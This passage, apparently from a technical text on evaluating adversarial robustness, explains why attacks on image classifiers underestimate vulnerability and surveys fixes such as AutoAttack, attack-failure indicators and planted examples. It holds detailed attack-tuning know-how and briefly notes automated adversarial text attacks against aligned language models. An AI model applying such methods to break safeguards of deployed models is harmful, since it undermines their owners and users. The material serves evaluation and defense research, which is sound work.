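An attack with a suitable objective and a correct gradient can still miss adversarial examples if it stops too soon, takes steps of the wrong size or starts from a poor point. Attack software usually comes with defaults for these settings, which researchers call hyperparameters. Two re-evaluations from 2018 show how much using a default can overstate a defense's robustness.

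### Steps, step sizes and starting points

Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed the defense in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). It trains a classifier to give similar logits to an image and to an adversarial version of it, by minimizing

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(\theta,x),\,f(\theta,x+\delta^*)\big).$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the adversarial change, $f$ gives the logits, $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of logits are, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that term. The developers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

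In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the developers' own evaluation code on the released model. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label on 98.6% of the images. The defense had made the loss bumpier around some images, which slowed the search but did not remove the adversarial examples. The developers acknowledged the result and said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released, so the 0.6% corrects their claim only for the released model.

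Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also tested two cheaper methods from the same paper. Clean logit pairing pairs the logits of unmodified images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. They trained classifiers for handwritten digits with each method and attacked them with three settings of PGD, all within a budget of 0.3 per pixel:

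| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing looks about three quarters as robust as adversarial training under the default settings in the first column, but almost none of that robustness remains under the most thorough search. Adversarial logit pairing did stay robust on digits, though it was hardly better than adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a model its developers had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

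PGD with $n$ steps of size $\alpha$ can move a pixel by at most $n\alpha$. The default attack's 40 steps of 0.01 were therefore enough to cross the budget of 0.3, though 20 would not have been, but it still failed. Small steps climb to the nearest peak of the loss and stay there, and on a distorted loss surface that peak is often too low for the attack to succeed. Larger steps can jump past it.

Restarts help for the same reason. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss for single images from 10,000 random starting points. On some images, the attack succeeded only from certain starting points. If one start in 1,000 works, an attack with ten starts has about a 1% chance of finding an adversarial example, while an attack with 10,000 starts almost always finds one. Mądry and colleagues found that many runs on their own model ended at similar losses, but an evaluator can't assume the same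 of a new defense.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the steps to check that success does not rise. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite one case that needed a million. They also recommend trying different step sizes and at least ten random starts.

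A curve that levels off shows only that this particular search has stopped improving. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes on models trained by two well-known methods. The loss usually leveled off after a few steps, at a lower value than a better search reached. In those runs, doubling the number of steps would have made no difference, and the evaluator would have had to change the step size to notice the problem.

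### A loss that saturates

Most PGD attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use to train classifiers. If $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the loss for the correct label $y$ and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the model gives the correct label a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so both parts of the gradient nearly vanish. A developer can cause this without changing any predictions by multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1, which keeps their order the same but makes the probabilities more extreme.

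Take a classifier with two labels, where the correct one leads by 2. The gradient of the loss is then the slope of that lead, with its sign reversed, multiplied by $k(1-p_y)$, where $k$ is the scaling constant:

| $k$ | Lead of the correct label | $1-p_y$ | Multiplier $k(1-p_y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 20 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 100 | 200 | $1.4\times10^{-87}$ | $1.4\times10^{-85}$ |

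PGD can tolerate a small gradient, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds an extremely small one to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in which almost every component of the gradient was zero. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, close to the 81.30% that the model achieves on unmodified images. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective, and better attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%. The developers had reported 43.17%, which was only about 3 points too high, but an evaluator who ran only the most common attack would have overstated the model's robustness by nearly 40 points.

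An attacker can avoid probabilities by raising the margin $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle disable it too. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference between logits, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

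Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is $(3-5)/(5-1)=-0.5$. Multiplying all three by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves the loss unchanged. The formula uses the third-largest logit because the second-largest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero.

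### Attacks that fail for different reasons

A longer search does not help if the defense blocks the information the attack relies on. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato and colleagues defined a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its true worst-case risk and the risk measured with that attack. The additional risk found by a stronger attack is a lower bound on this difference.

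They often used an attack called SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's outputs alone. It draws random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, measures the attacker's objective $J$ a short distance $\delta$ either way along each, and averages:

$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+\delta v_i)-J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i.$$

Because $\delta$ is a nonzero distance, the estimate can detect a jump in the output that an exact gradient misses. The table compares the kind of attack developers had used with a stronger one.

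| Defense | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | 75% | about 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet, 2/255) | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet, 2/255) | 36% | about 1% | Gradient averaged over random choices |
| Guided denoiser (ImageNet, 2/255) | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |

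The guided denoiser, a network that cleans an image before classification, won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know the defense. Its developers also reported a "white-box" test, but it used adversarial examples made for the classifier without the denoiser. Because the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, Uesato and colleagues could run PGD through the whole system. A search on the undefended classifier, however long, might still have missed the adversarial examples they found.

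Evaluators can choose from four broad kinds of attack, and each has its own blind spots:

| Kind | Information it uses | Example | What can stop it without real robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Parameters and gradients | PGD | Masked gradients |
| Score-based | Scores or probabilities | SPSA | Randomness, or scores cut off at a threshold |
| Label-only | The top label | Boundary Attack | Randomness, or too few queries |
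| Transfer | Another model | PGD on a substitute | A substitute too unlike the target |

The Boundary Attack moves along the border between two labels, keeping only steps that leave the image misclassified. It needs far more queries than a gradient attack, but a defense has fewer ways to stop it by accident. For transfer attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defense. They also suggest making adversarial examples that fool several substitutes at once.

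By contrast, an evaluator gains little from running both PGD and the basic iterative method. They take the same steps and differ only in that PGD starts from a random point near the image, so a flat loss stops both. Running many such variants can look thorough but tests little more than running one. Evaluators also should not rely on the attack that the developers used in adversarial training, since the model may have learned to resist that attack in particular.

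Score-based attacks can fail too. On Mosbach and colleagues' logit squeezing model, SPSA left accuracy at 54.1%. That was lower than the 70.6% under default PGD, a warning that something was wrong with PGD, but far above the 5.0% under a more thorough PGD attack.

The two kinds of attack have agreed much better on adversarially trained models. On one such model, Uesato and colleagues measured 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under a gradient attack, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD.

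### Counting the worst case for each input

An evaluator who runs several attacks has to combine their results into a single number. Suppose attack A breaks inputs 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B breaks inputs 5 to 8. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 60%. But a real attacker can use A on the first four inputs and B on the next four, which leaves only inputs 9 and 10 unbroken and a robust accuracy of 20%. If B were a near-copy of A and also broke inputs 1 to 4, the combined robust accuracy would still be 60%.

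Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model still classifies input $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. The right figure takes the minimum over attacks for each input, then the mean over inputs, and it can never exceed the score under the best single attack:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}\;\min_{a\in A} f(a(x))\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X} f(a(x)).$$

In the example, the left side is 20% and the right side is 60%. Carlini and colleagues note that the two are often close in practice, because one attack causes nearly all the errors. Reporting the left side still prevents a common confusion, in which defense 1 looks better under attack A, defense 2 looks better under attack B, and readers can't tell which is more robust.

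### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that didn't depend on how well its user chose the settings. They thought that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidance could get an evaluation wrong, because no reliable procedure worked without tuning for each defense. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and scores the worst case for each input.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of twice the budget, so that it can cross the allowed region quickly. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70,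 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and refines later. The exploration lasts longer if the user allows more steps.

The four components are:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, run against nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with nine target labels;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries.

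Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than adapting the step size did. Across 43 models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best fixed-step version of PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein then re-tested 49 published models that make no random choices. Accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a figure that the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. Some of the CIFAR-10 results show why the bundle needs different attacks:

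| Defense | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Alternative to cross-entropy in training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
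| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, a defense whose output changes in jumps, while Square Attack, which uses random search, did best. On the third model, Auto-PGD was nearly useless with the cross-entropy loss but broke the model completely with the targeted DLR loss.

AutoAttack's settings balance thoroughness against computation, so it can also stop too early. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice the queries and ten restarts on k-winners-take-all, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

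### RobustBench and the limits of a standard attack

In 2020, Croce, Hein and others turned these results into RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its leading model in 2026 correctly labels 93.68% of unmodified images and 73.71% under attack. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% under the same attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best RobustBench result is 42.66%.

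*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated that the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard average 53.44% accuracy under attack. On unmodified images, their accuracy averages 7.59 points below that of the same or a similar architecture trained normally.

A fixed test invites overfitting. Developers who try many ideas and keep those with the best AutoAttack score will select for real robustness, but also for anything that happens to hinder those four attacks. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that developers add to a network after adversarial training. It blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average value, so within that range the output is constant and the gradient is zero. AutoAttack scores rose on all three of these models, but attacks that used BPDA to get past the operator removed the gain:

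| Model | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, from 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, from 2023 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case the modified model ended up slightly below the original. The higher figures are still cited. In July 2026, Bunzel called the second of these models the most robust on CIFAR-10 and gave its accuracy as 75.28%.

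A simple transfer attack exposed another overestimate. One defense added a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made for the original network reduced the defense's score to 64.20%, below the original's leaderboard score of 66.56%.

RobustBench therefore also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy found by any valid attack, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. Its maintainers still argue that evaluators can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if they restrict which models they accept. RobustBench excludes models that make random choices or run an optimization loop while classifying, which rules out the diffusion purifiers.

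The leaderboard gives this argument some support. On CIFAR-10, other attacks have lowered an AutoAttack score by more than half a point for only four models: two with MeanSparse, the one with the differential equations, and k-winners-take-all. All four have an unusual component that interferes with the search. For ordinary networks with adversarial training, the largest correction is 0.13 points, and most scores have not changed. Those scores could still fall, since fewer people may have tried to break those models individually. Even so, a standard attack seems to be a good test of a standard network, but it is a poor test of the new mechanisms that most papers on defenses propose.

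Evaluators also run shortened versions of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and as a result reports scores about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. The models in fourth and fifth place on CIFAR-10 are only 0.38 points apart, so a shortened run can't determine which ranks higher.

### Proofs as a lower bound

Certified robustness means proving that no allowed change to a given image can alter the label the model assigns to it. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which no attack can provide.

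A simple way to prove robustness is to compute the range of values each unit can take under attack. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1-x_2$ and an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. The output can change by at most $2(0.1)+0.1=0.3$. If the output is the correct label's lead over its only rival, and that lead is 0.5 before the attack, the attacker cannot change the prediction. For a deep network, the evaluator computes these ranges one layer at a time, using each layer's ranges as inputs to the next. If the lowest possible logit of the correct label is above the highest possible logit of every other label, the image has a certificate, meaning that no allowed attack can change its predicted label.

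The ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation assumes the worst case for each unit separately, and there may be no single image that produces all the worst cases at once. Many safe images therefore get no certificate. If both the proof and the attack fail on an image, the image could still be either safe or vulnerable.

Verification and attacks can together bracket a model's true robust accuracy. RobustBench includes a small network whose developers trained it to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. For a model that classifies handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein report a proved accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96%. A stronger attack could lower either model's accuracy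 under attack by less than one percentage point.

The verified CIFAR-10 network has that certainty, but it labels only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly. The leading model on RobustBench labels 73.71% correctly even under attack, but it has no comparable proof, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to that figure. For ordinary networks, general methods of proof are often too slow even at modest size, and the bounds are usually too loose to be useful unless developers train the network with the proof in mind. Mosbach and colleagues point out that such training may interfere with the defense that an evaluator wants to test.

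A certificate also covers only the images someone has checked, and only against changes within the stated budget. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with proofs in cryptography, since a user cares about images the model has not yet seen. An evaluator can use a large random sample to estimate how often new images would get a certificate, provided that they come from the same source as the test set. But the proof does not cover those new images, or an attacker who rotates the picture instead of changing each pixel by a small amount.

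## Checking that the attack itself works

A bug in an attack can make a worthless defense look robust. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks very often fail only because the evaluator made a correctable error in applying them. Some errors are visible in the results, but others show up only when the evaluator runs the attack on a model it should break.

### Results that a working attack cannot produce

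Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. In most of them, an attacker with more options does no better than one with fewer. Since the attacker with more options could always copy the other, its search must have missed adversarial examples.

The simplest case is a one-step attack that beats an iterative one. PGD could take one full-sized step and stop, so it should do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method. If it does worse, it is probably stuck at a local peak of the loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should mostly move in the attacker's favor, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

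A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack either, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and run the same black-box attack. Evaluators should compare the two image by image, since averages can hide the problem. If each attack breaks 50 out of 100 images but only 30 are the same, the gradient attack missed 20 images that the black-box attack broke. The evaluator should check whether those 20 have something in common and find out why the gradient attack failed on them. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates this comparison, combines it with two other signals in a screening test for gradient masking, and reports that the combination works better than any one signal.

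Random sampling is a poor way to find adversarial examples, so if it succeeds where a gradient attack failed, that is a serious warning that the gradient attack isn't working properly. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying it on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples for each. The evaluator starts far from the original image and, after each success, samples only at smaller distances.

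A larger budget should never lower an attack's success rate, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers on voting data, found that Auto-PGD's success rate against one network fell at a larger budget. In two other networks, the gradient was exactly zero. The models were often so confident that the gradient was too small for floating-point arithmetic to represent, and a modified DLR loss fixed the problem.

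Finally, an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should succeed every time, since the attacker can replace the image with an image of something else. If it doesn't, the evaluator should fix the attack before reporting any result at a smaller budget.

### Reading an accuracy-against-budget curve

An evaluator can check several of these rules at once by plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget. The curve starts at the accuracy on unmodified images. It can never rise, and it should eventually reach zero. The table gives three invented examples:

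| Budget | Evaluation A | Evaluation B | Evaluation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4/255 | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 48% | 84% | 62% |
| 16/255 | 17% | 84% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 83% | 0% |

Evaluation A looks normal. In B, the attack hardly benefits from a larger perturbation budget and fails even with no limit, so the 84% accuracy at 8/255 is not credible. In C, accuracy rises between 8/255 and 16/255. The adversarial examples found at 8/255 are still valid at 16/255, so the true accuracy at 16/255 is at most the 62% measured at 8/255, and the evaluator should find out why the attack missed those examples at the larger budget.

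Some attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error. A single run of such an attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, because the evaluator can sort the images by the size of that change. PGD works at a fixed budget, so the evaluator can use binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each image.

How soon the curve should reach its minimum depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a handwritten digit after changes of 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. High accuracy at 0.2 on CIFAR-10 would therefore be suspicious.

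At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, it would be impossible. No pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from the middle of the scale, so the attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray picture. The classifier has to give that picture some label, and the label is right only for images that came from that class. If $P(y=k)$ is the share of images in class $k$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy at } 0.5 \;\le\; \max_k P(y=k).$$

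With ten equally common classes, the limit on accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing, for any classifier regardless of its training. A higher figure means that the attack failed to find the gray picture or anything better.

The same reasoning gives limits on robustness at smaller budgets. If two images from different classes are no more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the image halfway between them is within $\epsilon$ of both. A classifier can give that halfway image only one label, so it can't be robust on both originals.

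### Control experiments

Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking versions of the defense that ought to fail. Developers often add components for security and then make other changes to compensate for side effects. If the model still looks robust after an evaluator removes the security components, the other changes are probably interfering with the attack. If a defense has a setting that is supposed to control its strength, the attack should succeed when the evaluator turns that setting down. Someone who has written a new attack should first try it on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model built to be insecure, because it is easy to write an attack that doesn't work on any model.

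*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) used several of these controls. The defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of a network, and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. When an unlimited attack started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat", it produced cat-like features, which seemed to show that the defense's gradients were useful. The defense had also done well against AutoAttack.

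Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. When they fixed the random choices, the surface became much smoother, so randomness was causing most of the spikes. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tried the resulting images on the real defense. Its accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 fell as they improved the attack:

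| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over random choices | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |

Attackers also need to check their own attacks for errors. In an earlier version of the study, the attack ran in stages and measured the budget in each stage from the previous stage's output rather than the original image, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, discovered the error. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and used a separate program to test them against the original defense and data.

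### Six indicators of attack failure

Many of these checks depend on someone noticing a strange result. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six common failures of gradient attacks into automatic tests:

| Failure | What sets off the indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
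| Noisy loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws |
| Discarded success | The final image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image found |
| Early stop | The best loss was still improving by 1% or more of its total range over the last 10 steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the defense | Attack the whole defense |
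| Trapped search | An attack with no budget limit also fails | Change the loss |

For the early-stop indicator, let $b_0$ be the loss at the start and $b_i$ the lowest loss found by step $i$, with the loss defined so that the attacker wants to reduce it. After $n$ steps, the indicator computes the share of the total improvement that came in the last $k$:

$$D=\frac{b_{n-k}-b_n}{b_0-b_n}.$$

If the best loss fell from 5 to 1 over the whole attack and was 1.2 ten steps before the end, $D$ is 0.2/4, or 5%, which means the attack stopped too soon.

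The evaluator checks for missing gradients and noisy losses on a few images before running the attack, because either problem would make a full run pointless. The evaluator checks the next three indicators after the run. If none of them shows a problem but the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unlimited attack.

Attack code that discards adversarial examples it has already found has affected many published evaluations. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python attack libraries could do this because they returned the last image instead of the best one. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) later built AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same test conditions.

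Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defenses whose original evaluations were flawed or used attacks that did not converge, with 100 images for each. Following the remedies reduced accuracy to 9% or less in every case. The table shows four of these defenses and a model with adversarial training:

| Defense | Original accuracy | Failures detected | Accuracy after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
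| Defensive distillation | 95% | Missing gradient, trapped search | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Noisy loss, discarded success, early stop, trapped search | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | Early stop, trapped search | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Wrong target | 1% |
| Adversarial training | 48% | None | No fix needed |

The trapped-search indicator is harder to interpret. It also flagged six other published models under Auto-PGD, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. For one model, the unlimited attack failed on all ten images, which is a good reason to doubt the model's 90% accuracy. For the other five, which came from RobustBench, it failed on two to five images out of ten. Other attacks have since lowered the RobustBench scores of a few CIFAR-10 models by more than half a point, but none of these five is among them. An attack can apparently search poorly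 very far from the original image and still search well within 8/255, so a positive indicator is a reason to investigate further but does not by itself discredit a score.

The indicators cover only known failures of gradient attacks, so a different attack may still succeed even when no indicator is triggered. Fixing a wrong target or a trapped search also requires a person to design a better attack.

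### Planting adversarial examples

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter a defended classifier so that an adversarial example definitely exists, and then run the original attack on it. For each test image, their procedure is:

1. Make random variants of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its edge.
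2. Run them through every layer of the network except the last, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer to label the original and inner variants 0 and the edge variants 1, without any mistakes. Skip the image if this is impossible.
4. Attack the new two-label classifier, starting from the original image.

Every edge variant is within the budget and has the wrong label, so an attack that finds no adversarial example is too weak. Most of the network is unchanged, so whatever hindered the attack on the real defense will probably hinder it in this test too. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of the images.

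The planted examples must not be too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try about as many random changes as the attack has queries. If random guessing does as well as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack works. But if the test is too hard, even an attack that breaks the real defense could fail. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random guessing does much worse.

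For a defense with a detector, they plant examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may reject very little in the new task. So they add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector *rejects*. Passing both tests suggests that the attack takes the detector into account.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven defenses. For the first, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With those statistics frozen and the number of PGD steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack scored perfectly on the test and lowered the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The second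 was a detector whose developers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both the detector and the classifier reduced its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two flawed evaluations that passed show gaps in the test. One used a sound attack but gave it the classifier's prediction instead of the true label. If the classifier was already wrong, the attack could push it toward the right answer. The test could not expose this error because the planted classifier is always right at the start. In the other, random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

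They also tested improved attacks that had broken the thirteen defenses, and four of those attacks failed the test. An attack that fails the test can therefore still refute a claim, since any adversarial example it finds is valid, but its failure to find one is poor evidence of robustness. When Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluation of the ensemble defense, the evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

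Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant weak spots during training instead. They give a few training images the wrong label, train the defense as usual, and select the images for which the model learned that label. They then check whether an attack can restore the right one. With 1% of the images mislabeled, PGD did so for 91.10% of the selected images in a model with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, compared with a 36.82% success rate on ordinary images. This gap is unsurprising because Jung and Szyller deliberately chose images they expected to lie near the boundary between two labels. Their method also doesn't guarantee that a solution exists within the budget, so an attempt could fail because of either the attack or the model.

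Both kinds of check are harder with language models. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the unlimited-budget test does not apply directly to them, because even attackers who could write anything needed considerable manual work to break the models. Planted or known examples are still useful. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used brute force to show that adversarial texts existed for certain models, yet the best automated text attacks of the time failed to find them.

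### Detectors that would imply a breakthrough

An evaluator can sometimes doubt a result without running any code. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust at budget $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. A detector is robust in this sense if it labels the original image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every changed image within $\epsilon$.

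Suppose an attacker changes an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the new classifier uses its label. If not, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is close enough. Any accepted image $x'$ will also have the right label, since

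$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon.$$

Tramèr used this to compare detectors with the best classifiers of the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 images had an error rate of 5% on ordinary images, missed up to 19% of attacks at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, and falsely rejected up to 20% of natural images. Together these errors affect at most 44% of images, so at least 56% remain secure. This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any in existence. None of their developers had claimed such an advance, and most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

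Tramèr acknowledges a weak point in the argument. The implied classifier is impractical because searching through nearby images is far too slow for a neural network, and an impractical classifier might be much more robust than a practical one. Tramèr considers this unlikely with current methods, because robustness seems to be limited by training data rather than computation, and the construction needs no extra data. Results backed by mathematical proofs fit this view. One certified classifier has 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255.

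A detector can also fail completely even when the robustness claimed for it is plausible. "The Odds are Odd" implied 66% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier reached 79%, so this comparison would not have cast doubt on the claim, but Tramèr and colleagues had already evaded the detector completely.

### The Sabre case

Sabre is a defense that filters an image or sound recording before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted it in 2024. Its developers reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of code.

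The published results already contained impossible figures. Sabre appeared to have about 92.66% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image gray. On speech commands, its accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so a working attack cannot raise accuracy. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the Sabre paper, and it identified both problems.

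Carlini also listed recommendations from 2019 that the evaluation had not followed:

- PGD with 100 steps left accuracy higher than a one-step attack did, but the developers had not resolved this.
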